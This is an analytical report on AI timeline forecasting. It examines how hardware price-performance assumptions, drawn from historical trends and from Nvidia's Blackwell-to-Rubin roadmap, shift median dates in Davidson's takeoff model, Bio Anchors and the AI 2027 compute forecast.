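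| Version | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original interactive model | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth trends only | late 2034 |
| New automation estimate only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The first change combines faster hardware progress with faster growth in spending and algorithms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hardware. Crox says it raises the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year (Alexander's later table has 3.6 and 10.7). Hardware accounts for between 4% and 15% of the increase Crox gives, measured in orders of magnitude (OOM). The original model had FLOP per dollar doubling about every three years, or 0.10 OOM a year, and Crox replaced this with growth of 35% to 60% a year, or 0.13 to 0.20 OOM. If hardware accounts for the same share of the shift in the date, which is only a rough guide, it brought full automation forward by less than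 a year (own calculation).

The second change was to the training requirement. Crox estimated that AI systems from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and had used the equivalent of about 10^27 FLOP. Davidson's best guess is that going from 1% to 100% automation takes 6 OOM more compute. Starting from 2.5% therefore put full automation at about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The 2.5% is the weakest number in the rerun, because Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable and acknowledged that the estimate was hard to support with evidence.

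Separately, the two changes bring the date forward by about five and eight years, but together they bring it forward by only eleven or twelve. A lower training requirement leaves fewer orders of magnitude to cover, so faster growth saves less time.

The 2030 date usually quoted from the rerun is an average over scenarios whose dates range from 2026 in the aggressive case to 2035 in the conservative one. Crox modelled these scenarios in spreadsheets where growth follows fixed paths, and added the effect of AI labour by hand near the end. The economic loop from AI to chips therefore had little influence on the 2030 figure. He defended the simplification by arguing that AI contributes little to research progress until about a year before AGI, which fits the doubling times in Davidson's slides.

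### Disputes over the hardware parameters

The most obvious objection is that r comes from a period when transistors were still shrinking, and chips may now be close to physical limits. Davidson responds in his report that his equation already makes each doubling harder than the last, and that the decline in r makes later doublings harder still. He adds that a new technology might improve faster than the present one. But he had not investigated the limits in detail, and he agrees that doing so could plausibly show his forecast to be too optimistic.

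So far the forecast has been wrong in the other direction. The model predicted that FLOP per dollar would improve more slowly during the 2020s than before, because the growth of accumulated research was slowing. Improvement has instead sped up, and Epoch AI measured it at 49% a year from 2023. Smaller number formats may explain part of the increase, but Davidson had also pointed out a likely cause of such an error in advance. He counted all semiconductor research, about $80 billion a year, although only a few billion dollars went to designing AI chips. Spending on AI chip design had probably grown faster and had more room to grow. He thought this narrow measure was better for short forecasts and the broad one for long forecasts, since entirely new kinds of chips depend on general research. The model may therefore underestimate hardware progress in the near term and overestimate it later.

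One reader asked whether the delay before new chips arrive could be much longer than the model assumes. After a rapid improvement in design, the industry might need new chip factories and also new factories to make the machines inside them. The objection has some merit, because under Davidson's own doubling times, delays matter most when the industry would be expanding fastest. Making more chips seems to matter less. When Crox raised the growth of spending on semiconductors after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year, takeoff shortened by only about four months.

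### When feedback amplifies an error in the hardware rate

The equations give a simple test for whether a mistake about hardware grows or fades. Doubling S multiplies FLOP per dollar by 2^r. If the budget for running AI stays the same, researchers can then run 2^r times as much AI, which multiplies yearly research by 2^(r × f). For the growth of S to speed up, yearly research has to more than double. That happens when r × f is greater than 1:

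**the hardware loop accelerates by itself when f > 1/r**

The threshold is 19% of research tasks with r at 5.2, 23% with r at 4.3, and 14% with r at 7.1. These figures were calculated for this report from the simple version of the automation model, which leaves out bottlenecks. Including them would raise all three.

Below the threshold, feedback dampens errors. Suppose chip companies double their research budgets once, then go back to increasing them by the usual 4.5% a year. FLOP per dollar at first grows twice as fast, but half of the extra growth is gone after nine years (our calculation) because S has become larger. The larger budgets therefore act like a one-off gain in FLOP per dollar, spread over many years.

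Above the threshold, two forecasts that start with slightly different hardware rates keep diverging, and the gap in computation can become very large while the delay in years stays modest. For example, suppose chips deliver half as much computation per dollar as a forecaster expected, a shortfall of 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOM). At the average pre-takeoff growth of 0.46 OOM a year, this delays the start of takeoff by about eight months. AI labour in the model depends on what AI can do, not on the date, so the rest of the path also happens about eight months later. Growth is much faster one year before full automation, when the median doubling times imply about 2.5 OOM a year from hardware and software together. At that rate, an eight-month delay leaves the developer about 1.6 OOM behind near the original arrival date.

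In an extrapolative model in which growth speeds up in a fixed year, the developer would make up the same 0.3 OOM shortfall in less than two months at the faster rate. A feedback model gives a longer delay because the shortfall also postpones the speed-up.

The effect of faster hardware progress also depends on its cause. Epoch AI's 49% a year is about 40% in Davidson's continuous terms. If S has been growing by 4.5%, r must be almost 9, and growth of 17% in S would eventually make FLOP per dollar double every five or six months. If r is still 5.2, S must have been growing by nearly 8%, and the eventual doubling time is nine months, as before (own calculation). Both explanations fit the same chip prices, but the first implies an even larger acceleration later, while the second implies only that the industry began raising its research spending early.

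Crox set the growth of labour and capital in chip research before wake-up to the rates Davidson used after it. Nvidia's research budget was already growing by 19% a year before 2021, which supports this choice. The question of how fast research inputs were growing also arises for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model. A measured price trend doesn't separate the effect of extra spending from that of better returns, so anyone fitting a model of this kind also needs data on what chip companies spend on research.

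## What rates of price-performance growth do historical trends and chip roadmaps imply?

Nvidia's announced chips imply that price-performance will double about every 2.4 years up to 2030 (our calculation). That is slightly slower than the 2.1 years Epoch AI measured for machine-learning chips up to 2021. The roadmap figure is much less certain because reported prices for the same system differ widely. It could range from 1.4 to 5.5 years, depending on which prices a forecaster uses.

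### The measured trends

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) collects estimates dating back to the 1940s. The economist William Nordhaus found that computing power per dollar grew by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that FLOP per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years. For graphics chips, Epoch AI fitted trends to a dataset that Hyperbolic, a computing vendor, describes as covering 470 models released between 2006 and 2021. The table converts growth rates to doubling times where needed.

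| Source | Period | Hardware | Measure, per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, citing Nordhaus | 1940–2001 | Computers of all kinds | Standard operations per second | 1.6 years |
| AI Impacts, citing Sandberg and Bostrom | 1940s–2000s | General-purpose processors | FLOP per second | 2.3 years |
| AI Impacts, citing Muehlhauser and Rieber | 2000–2014 | General-purpose processors | Instructions per second | 1.2 years |
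| Davidson | 2008–2018 | Not limited to graphics chips | FLOP | 3.0 years |
| AI Impacts | about 2011–2017 | Cheapest hardware on sale | 32-bit FLOP per second | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | All graphics chips in the dataset | 32-bit FLOP per second | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | Graphics chips used in machine learning | 32-bit FLOP per second | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | Operations per second × bits per number | 1.7 years |

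The choice of period matters because growth has sped up and slowed down several times. Nordhaus found that price-performance grew by less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, then by about 80% a year from 1980. At those rates, a forecaster who extended the earlier trend in 1980 would have expected a doubling time of more than 2.6 years, but it was about 1.2 years over the next two decades. Extending the faster trend into the slowdown of 2008–2018 could have led a forecaster to overestimate growth instead. AI Impacts saw no sign that progress was slowing further or recovering between 2011 and 2017.

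The choice of hardware matters just as much. Epoch AI's graphics-chip data cover the whole slow decade but give a doubling time of 2.1 to 2.5 years. AI Impacts followed the cheapest hardware at each date, while Epoch AI fitted a line through hundreds of models. The measure of performance can also change the result. Sandberg and Bostrom used the same processor records to get doubling times of 1.7 years for instructions per second and 2.3 years for FLOP per second.

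The 32-bit series don't measure the faster, less precise arithmetic that AI training uses. They can also leave out running costs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which charts Epoch AI's data, counts only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling or buildings.

Epoch AI's newest series adjusts for numerical precision by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. The series also weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so the average can rise when buyers switch to better existing chips.

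The 90% confidence interval for the newest doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which includes the 2.1 years estimated from older data. The newest estimate is weak evidence that progress has permanently sped up, because it draws on only three years of data, dominated by the change from the H100 to Blackwell. The 2.1-year estimate is the better trend to extend to 2030 because its data span about five times as long and cover the right kind of chip.

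### What Nvidia's announced chips would deliver

Nvidia receives most of the money spent on AI chips. It sells its chips in racks, cabinets of linked chips that work as one system. Its Blackwell generation came in two versions, GB200 and GB300. After Blackwell, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) lists Rubin for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028.

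A fair comparison has to use the same number format for every system. The calculation below uses 8-bit arithmetic because Nvidia has given an 8-bit training speed for every system up to Rubin Ultra. Nvidia rates a Rubin rack of 72 GPUs at 1.26 EFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP per second). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* reports 0.36 EFLOPS for a GB300 rack, citing Nvidia's slides. The GB200 has the same 8-bit speed. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* reports 5 EFLOPS for a Rubin Ultra rack.

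Prices are much harder to establish, because Nvidia doesn't publish them. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* relies on a source who puts a GB200 rack at $2.8–3.4 million, a GB300 rack at $6–6.5 million and a Rubin rack at $5–7 million. Some quotes leave out a proper warranty. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) gives about $5 million for a GB300 rack, based on purchase orders from summer 2026. The highest Rubin figure is a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million, which PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* describes as the price cloud providers pay.

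To turn speed and price into FLOP per dollar, a forecaster also needs to assume how long and how well the buyer uses the rack:

**FLOP per dollar = peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × seconds in use / price**

A GB200 rack that costs $3.1 million and runs at half its peak speed for three years provides (0.36 × 10^18 × 0.5 × 9.5 × 10^7) / (3.1 × 10^6), or about 5.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Assuming a different fraction of peak speed or a different lifetime would change every row by the same factor, so the growth rate would stay the same.

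| System | First sales | 8-bit speed per rack | Reported price | FLOP per dollar (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | Late 2024 | 0.36 EFLOPS | $2.8–3.4 million | 5.0–6.1 × 10^18 |
| GB300 | Mid-2025 | 0.36 EFLOPS | $5–6.5 million | 2.6–3.4 × 10^18 |
| Rubin | Autumn 2026 | 1.26 EFLOPS | $5–7.8 million | 7.6–11.9 × 10^18 |
| Rubin Ultra, as first announced | Planned for 2027 | 5 EFLOPS | $7–8.8 million | 27–34 × 10^18 |
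| Feynman | Planned for 2028 | Not announced | – | – |

Speed rises 3.5-fold from GB200 to Rubin, while the midpoint of the reported prices rises from $3.1 million to $6.4 million, so a dollar buys about 1.7 times as many FLOP. The two systems reached buyers about 1.8 years apart, which gives a price-performance doubling time of 2.4 years. Pairing the highest GB200 price with the lowest Rubin price shortens the doubling time to 1.4 years, and the opposite pairing lengthens it to 5.5 years.

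The GB300 would be a misleading starting point because it was a step backwards in 8-bit FLOP per dollar. Nvidia built it mainly for running trained models, and its higher price pays for things like faster 4-bit arithmetic. Starting from the GB300 instead would give a doubling time of less than ten months at midpoint prices, but that rate would count the recovery from this low point as progress.

#### Rubin Ultra and Feynman

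At the prices in the table, Rubin Ultra would triple Rubin's FLOP per dollar in a year or two, but there are good reasons to leave that jump out of the projection.

Nvidia had planned to put four compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, into each Rubin Ultra package, but reportedly switched to two because of manufacturing concerns (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging* (2026) describes the suspected cause: the large package warps slightly during production, and a bend of a few thousandths of a millimetre can stop a die from making full contact with the wiring beneath it. If performance scales with the number of dies, the planned rack of 144 packages would do about 2.5 EFLOPS instead of 5.

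The rack itself has also slipped by more than a year, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as summarised in *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (The News International, 2026). *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) adds that customers rejected a stopgap design. Nvidia nevertheless said in November 2026 that its roadmap was on track.

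The price quotes for Rubin Ultra don't look credible either. Morgan Stanley puts the GPUs in a Rubin rack at almost $4 million. Twice as many GPUs at the same price per GPU would cost nearly $8 million, which is most or all of a $7–8.8 million quote before adding processors, networking or cooling. If the rack price instead rises in proportion to the number of GPUs, Rubin Ultra gives the same FLOP per dollar as Rubin.

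Price-performance growth can't yet be estimated from Nvidia's planned Feynman GPU. TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* lists new memory and networking but no speed. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive didn't discuss what follows Feynman. A roadmap-based projection to 2030 therefore rests on one completed step, from Blackwell to Rubin, and an assumption that later generations will repeat it.

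### Why performance rises faster than value for money

Nvidia claimed that the original Rubin Ultra rack would be 14 times as fast as a GB300 rack. The new rack was to hold 576 compute dies instead of 144, and each die would do 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic (4 × 3.5 = 14). The fourfold increase in dies is mostly a bigger purchase, since four GB300 racks would also have 576 dies. This is hard to see from the product names, because "NVL576" meant a single rack with 576 dies in 2025, but SemiAnalysis (2026) used it for a system of several racks.

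The step from GB300 to Rubin is more informative, because both racks hold 72 packages with two dies each.

| Rubin compared with GB300, per GPU | Gain |
|---|---|
| Largest increase in FLOP per second that Nvidia claims | 5× |
| 8-bit speed | 3.5× |
| 8-bit speed per dollar (arithmetic) | 2.2× |
| 16-bit speed | 1.6× |
| 16-bit speed per dollar (arithmetic) | 1.0× |

According to Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*, Rubin has 336 billion transistors. That is 1.6 times Blackwell's 208 billion, and 16-bit speed rose by the same factor. A Rubin transistor therefore does no more 16-bit arithmetic than a Blackwell one. Adding transistors makes a GPU faster but improves price-performance only if each transistor gets cheaper.

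*Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) lists claimed speedups over the GB300 of 1.6x to 5x. The low end is for 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has redesigned the chip around shorter, less precise numbers, so a Rubin GPU is more than four times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, compared with about twice as fast for a GB300. Developers who can train in 8-bit benefit, but this is another one-off gain, since Nvidia can give up only so much of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

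Nvidia's headline speeds also depend on how it counts calculations. Its 4-bit figure of 3.6 EFLOPS for a Rubin rack is "sparse", meaning it applies when the chip can skip some of the calculations. The "dense" figure for 4-bit training is 2.52 EFLOPS. When Nvidia first announced Rubin, Tom's Hardware reported the 3.6 EFLOPS as dense.

According to the Morgan Stanley estimates in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, the GPUs in a Rubin rack cost 57% more than those in a GB300 rack, which alone cancels the gain in 16-bit speed. Memory costs rose even faster, by 435% to $2.0 million per rack. These figures imply that if memory had cost the same as in a GB300 rack, the Rubin rack would cost about $6.2 million instead of $7.8 million and give 26% more FLOP per dollar than it does at the higher price. A May 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts memory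 at nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips.

Price-performance can improve without better chips if suppliers cut their margins. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, which means it charged about four times what its products cost to make. Cutting that margin to 50% would halve prices and so double price-performance. The gain would be one-off, however, and even selling at cost would give only two doublings in total. Tom's Hardware reports that server makers struggle to keep a 10% margin, so they have much less room to cut prices.

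Margins can have a large effect on price-performance. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. An outside customer would get less performance per dollar.

Over longer periods, chip speed has outpaced price-performance by a large but steady margin. In Epoch AI's comparison, the GB300 is about 200 times as fast as Nvidia's P100 from 2016 and costs 5.5 times as much, so it is 37 times as cost-effective. These ratios imply that over the nine years, speed doubled every 1.2 years and price-performance every 1.7 years. Using the growth in chip speed as the hardware rate in a timeline model would overstate price-performance growth by the full increase in chip price.

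Peak speed can also overstate the performance a buyer gets. Hardwareluxx's *Für Vera Rubin* reports that Nvidia lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth by 11% and its chip-to-chip bandwidth by 17%. Neither change affects the FLOP figures above, but chips that wait longer for data achieve a smaller fraction of their peak.

### Why the growth in chips sold is a different number

An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. This looks like a price-performance doubling time, but it measures the combined computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter. That total depends on how much buyers spend as well as on what a dollar buys:

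**computing power sold = dollars spent × performance per dollar**

Epoch AI's price-performance data let us separate growth in spending from growth in performance per dollar. Quarterly spending on the chips it tracks rose from about $22 billion at the start of 2024 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, or roughly 1.8-fold a year. Performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives growth in computing power of about 2.6-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold that Epoch AI reports for computing power sold since 2024. Measured in orders of magnitude, more than half of this growth came from higher spending.

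A timeline model already has a separate input for spending, so entering a nine-month doubling time for price-performance would count budget growth twice. That doubling time is equivalent to 2.5-fold growth a year, or 0.40 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.17 for Epoch AI's measured price-performance. After four years, the model's FLOP per dollar would be about eight times too high.

The finding covers all buyers, who use many of the chips to run AI systems instead of training them, so it doesn't measure one developer's spending on a training run. It also covers new chips sold, not the total number in use. Total sales can grow quickly because more companies are buying, even if nobody makes a larger training run. Sales grew about sixfold a year in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

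Several other fast growth rates also don't measure performance per dollar. The newsletter Superintelligence cites an Epoch AI study in which the leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as powerful each year, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing 1.6-fold. Owners pay for the extra chips and also pay more for each one. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total computing power doubled. The average chip therefore became about 1.2 times as powerful, but the growth in FLOP per dollar can't be calculated without prices.

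Sales revenue is no better as a substitute, because the number of racks it implies depends on the assumed price. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If all of that came from racks, it would equal about 4,000 racks at $5 million each or about 2,600 at $7.8 million.

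### Rates to 2030

The roadmap-based rates below come from the improvement in 8-bit arithmetic between GB200 and Rubin, assuming that later generations improve at the same pace. The trend-based rate comes from Epoch AI's data on machine-learning chips.

| Projection (growth rates are arithmetic) | Yearly growth | Doubling time | OOM a year | Gain over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend-based | 40% | 2.1 years | 0.15 | 3.8× |
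| Roadmap-based, low | 14% | 5.5 years | 0.06 | 1.7× |
| Roadmap-based, central | 34% | 2.4 years | 0.13 | 3.2× |
| Roadmap-based, high | 62% | 1.4 years | 0.21 | 6.9× |

The central case uses midpoint prices and assumes that Rubin Ultra only maintains the pace of improvement. If generations are two years apart, Feynman and its successor in about 2030 would each have to multiply FLOP per dollar by about 1.8.

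Epoch AI's own measure, bit-operations per second per dollar, provides a check on this. A Rubin GPU does 3.5 × 10^16 dense 4-bit operations a second. At Morgan Stanley's estimated price of roughly $55,000, it scores about 2.5 × 10^12, or 1.8 times the average for chips bought at the end of 2025. Growth of 49% a year would reach this level in mid-2027, so Rubin could sustain Epoch AI's recent trend if it makes up most purchases by then. This calculation uses 4-bit arithmetic, which is less established for training, and chip prices that exclude the rest of the rack.

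In the low case, Rubin racks cost $7.8 million and the prices of later systems rise at a similar rate. Memory is the most likely reason. Nvidia attributed the latest increase in its supply commitments, which reached $390 billion in October 2026, mainly to multiyear memory contracts. Price-performance could grow even more slowly than in this case. If Feynman were 1.6 times as fast as Rubin, with no further gain from redesigning the chip around lower-precision number formats, any price increase above 60% would make FLOP per dollar fall. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's prediction that 32-bit performance will plateau also supports the low case.

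The high case requires cheap Rubin racks at about $5 million and the same improvement in each later generation. Chip prices alone support a rate this fast. Epoch AI's data imply that a GB200 GPU cost about $37,000, and a $55,000 Rubin would then work out to a price-performance doubling time of about a year and a half. Competition could also help lower prices, since Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly to other companies. But the high case needs 2.8 doublings in four years, and cutting Nvidia's margin to 50% would provide only one. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter, according to RTTNews' *NVIDIA Q3 Profit More Than Doubles* (2026). If rising costs explain that fall, it won't lower prices for buyers.

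The roadmap deserves some weight until 2028 because it reveals problems that a historical trend can't, such as the delayed racks and the price of memory. It includes no announced chips for 2029 and 2030, so the trend-based rate is the better guide for those years.

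## How far do median dates move when a roadmap replaces the historical trend?

Replacing the historical trend with Nvidia's roadmap up to 2030 moves the median date by about a month at the central roadmap rate. The high and low rates move it by between three months and just over a year and a half. The median moves further only if a forecaster assumes that the roadmap's rate will continue long after the last announced chips.

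No published study seems to have put a chip roadmap into Bio Anchors or the Full Takeoff Model, so the results below come from arithmetic on two earlier examples. In the Bio Anchors-like example with a spending limit, price-performance doubles every 2.5 years and the wait is 24.2 years. In the recent-rates example, it doubles every 2.1 years and the wait is 4.9 years.

### Four faster years or a permanent change

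A roadmap covers only a few years, so the forecaster has to decide what happens next. One option is to use the roadmap's rate until 2030 and then return to the trend rate. The other is to keep the roadmap's rate for the rest of the forecast. With the first option, the shift in the date is roughly:

**shift = years covered × (roadmap rate − trend rate) / growth per year near the arrival date**

If a roadmap implied a doubling time of one year, which is faster than anything Nvidia has announced, price-performance in the Bio Anchors-like example would grow by 0.301 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year instead of 0.120. After four years, the developer would be 0.72 OOM ahead of the historical trend. Near the arrival date, spending has reached its limit and effective compute grows by only 0.234 OOM a year, so this lead shortens the wait by 3.1 years, to 21.1 years.

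If the one-year doubling never ends, the wait is 14.5 years. The developer then closes the gap before its budget reaches the limit, so it avoids the slow final stretch.

In the recent-rates example, four years at the faster rate shorten the wait from 4.9 years to 4.3. Making that rate permanent shortens it by only another two weeks, because the developer has almost closed the gap by then.

The same calculation with the roadmap rates gives these waits, in years:

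| Doubling time under the roadmap (all waits are arithmetic) | Bio Anchors-like, roadmap for four years | Bio Anchors-like, roadmap rate permanent | Recent rates, roadmap for four years | Recent rates, roadmap rate permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No roadmap, trend only | 24.2 | 24.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Low, 5.5 years | 25.4 | 33.7 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Central, 2.4 years | 24.1 | 23.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| High, 1.4 years | 22.6 | 17.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
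| Illustration, 1 year | 21.1 | 14.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

In the Bio Anchors-like example, a permanent high rate brings the median date forward by seven years. Less than a quarter of that shift comes from the four roadmap years, and the rest comes from an assumption about chips that nobody has announced. Each year that the high rate lasts beyond 2030 brings the date forward by about another five months. If the roadmap counts only until 2028, when its announced chips end, a temporary high rate shifts the date by half as much.

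The central roadmap rate shortens the wait in one example and lengthens it in the other, because it lies between their trend rates. A forecaster who reports that a roadmap "shortens timelines" therefore has to say which trend it replaced. If the Bio Anchors-like example used the 2.1-year trend, its wait would be 22.1 years without the roadmap, and using the central roadmap rate for four years would lengthen it to 22.3 years.

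#### When the roadmap is slower than the trend

Four years at the low rate delay the Bio Anchors-like date by just over a year and the recent-rates date by about four months. These delays may be overestimates, because memory costs, the most likely cause of the low rate, could fall again. If they fell in the early 2030s, price-performance would temporarily grow faster than the trend and recover part of the loss.

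For the high rate, too, "returning to the trend" can mean returning to the trend's rate, as the table assumes, or to the trend line itself. Some of Rubin's improvement is a one-off gain from the shift to 8-bit arithmetic. If such gains merely arrive early, progress could be slow after 2030. A pause of about three years would bring price-performance back to Cotra's line, and the long forecast would not change.

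#### The effect on Bio Anchors itself

In the earlier approximation of Cotra's 2020 model, where algorithmic gains also have a limit, the choice between temporary and permanent matters even more.

| Roadmap rate, with Cotra's other 2020 inputs | Median, roadmap for four years (arithmetic) | Median, roadmap rate permanent (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2053 | 2074 |
| Central | 2052 | 2051 |
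| High | 2050 | 2044 |

When a roadmap replaces the historical trend only temporarily, all three medians stay within about three years of each other, but when it replaces the trend permanently, they spread over 30 years. Most of that spread is on the late side, after spending and algorithms have reached their limits.

Updating the current price of computation moves the median more than using the roadmap's rate for four years does. On Cotra's 2020 path, a dollar buys about 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP in autumn 2026. A Rubin rack at the midpoint of its reported prices provides about 14 times as much per dollar in 8-bit arithmetic, which would move her median to about 2047. In 16-bit arithmetic, the format Cotra had in mind, it provides only about three times as much, which would move the median to about 2050 (our calculation). The choice of number format alone shifts the median by nearly three years,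 more than any of the roadmap rates does when used for four years.

#### The effect on the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's model has no input for a price-performance rate, so the closest substitute is to treat the roadmap's four years as an external gain or loss. Simple arithmetic at the model's pre-takeoff rates (a 3.1-year doubling time and 0.46 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year) puts AGI about a year earlier under the high roadmap, three months earlier under the central one, and four or five months later under the low one.

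If cumulative spending on chip research keeps growing by 4.5% a year, making the high rate permanent would require raising the returns to that research, r, to about 11, well above any of Davidson's historical estimates. The same four years of progress could also come from cumulative spending growing by 9.5% a year with r unchanged. That seems the more natural interpretation of a roadmap written during an investment boom, and under it there is no reason to expect the same pace once research spending stops accelerating.

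### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

The best-known published forecast built partly on chip plans is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. It estimated how much computing power the world would have for AI by the end of 2027, measured in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing performance.

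Dean projected that chip efficiency, measured as performance per unit of chip area, would improve 1.35-fold a year and that the total area of AI chips produced would grow 1.65-fold a year. Together these give about 2.25-fold growth a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

Dean took the efficiency figure of 1.35 from the historical trend in Epoch AI's data, then checked it against a roadmap of upcoming chips. He expected Nvidia's Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic while using 2.4 times as much chip area. That is a 2.5-fold efficiency gain over three years, which matches the trend. His Rubin figures came from rumours and did not yet include the details that Nvidia announced in March 2025.

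The production figure depends more directly on manufacturers' plans. Dean expected production to be limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. Making the silicon was not the constraint, since AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at the chipmaker TSMC in 2023. Suppliers were planning growth of about 1.6-fold a year in both memory and packaging. He thought they would beat those plans and double their raw capacity each year, but lose some of the gain because newer chips are harder to make.

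#### How it compares with events up to late 2026

Epoch AI has since published estimates for several of the quantities that Dean forecast. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) covers the world total and spending, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers individual developers.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, perhaps 16 million operating |
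| World AI compute, mid-2026 | About 27 million (interpolated) | About 31 million sold (arithmetic) |
| Leading developer's compute, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million (9% of the total) | OpenAI, 1.7 million |
| Rubin's 16-bit speed compared with Blackwell's | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Largest training run completed by early 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest known run |
| World spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |

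Dean's forecast of total compute has been very good so far. His figure for the end of 2025 was between the number of chips sold and the number probably running. For mid-2026, multiplying Epoch AI's figure of about 12 million chips sold by mid-2025 by 2.6-fold growth over the following year, as reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on Epoch AI's data, gives about 31 million sold. If chips still take about three months to install, roughly 25 million were operating by then, and Dean's figure is again between the two.

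The two sources count H100-equivalents slightly differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their 8-bit speed, whereas Dean multiplies speed by the number of bits. The two counts are usually close because halving the number of bits tends to double a chip's speed. They could differ more for Rubin, whose 8-bit speed improved much more than its 16-bit speed. Few Rubin chips had reached buyers by mid-2026, so the comparison mainly tests the Blackwell part of Dean's forecast. It is too early to check his forecasts of 40 million for the end of 2026 and 100 million for the end of 2027.

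Dean's price assumptions were reasonably accurate until the end of 2025. He assumed that FLOP per dollar would improve about 1.4-fold a year, and the measured rate since 2023 is 1.49-fold. He was also right that the gain would be larger in 2025 than in 2024. His total cost per H100-equivalent, which includes the data centre, falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $40,000 in 2024 and $25,000 in 2025, so a dollar buys 25% more compute in 2024 and 60% more in 2025. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar for purchased chips rose 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025.

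According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), the capital spending of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Spending has therefore run well above Dean's forecast while compute has run only a little above it, which suggests that a dollar is buying less compute than he expected. This evidence is indirect, because capital spending includes buildings, power equipment, chips that aren't yet running and projects unrelated to AI. But Epoch AI also reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Dean expected competition for chips to raise prices and cut the yearly gain in FLOP per dollar to 1.2-fold in 2027, but this may have happened a year early.

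#### Why more compute didn't produce the forecast training runs

The largest miss is in the size of training runs, which matters most for a compute-based timeline. The largest run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4, was an eighth of the size Dean expected by early 2026. Larger runs may exist, since developers have disclosed little about their recent models. But a shortage of chips can't explain the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that works out to about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in three months.

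A better explanation is that developers used their chips for work other than final training runs. Dean assumed that the leading company would devote 40% of its compute to training runs in 2024 and 2025, and only 4% or 5% to research experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and serving users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Bio Anchors would not capture this either, because it is based only on what a developer can afford.

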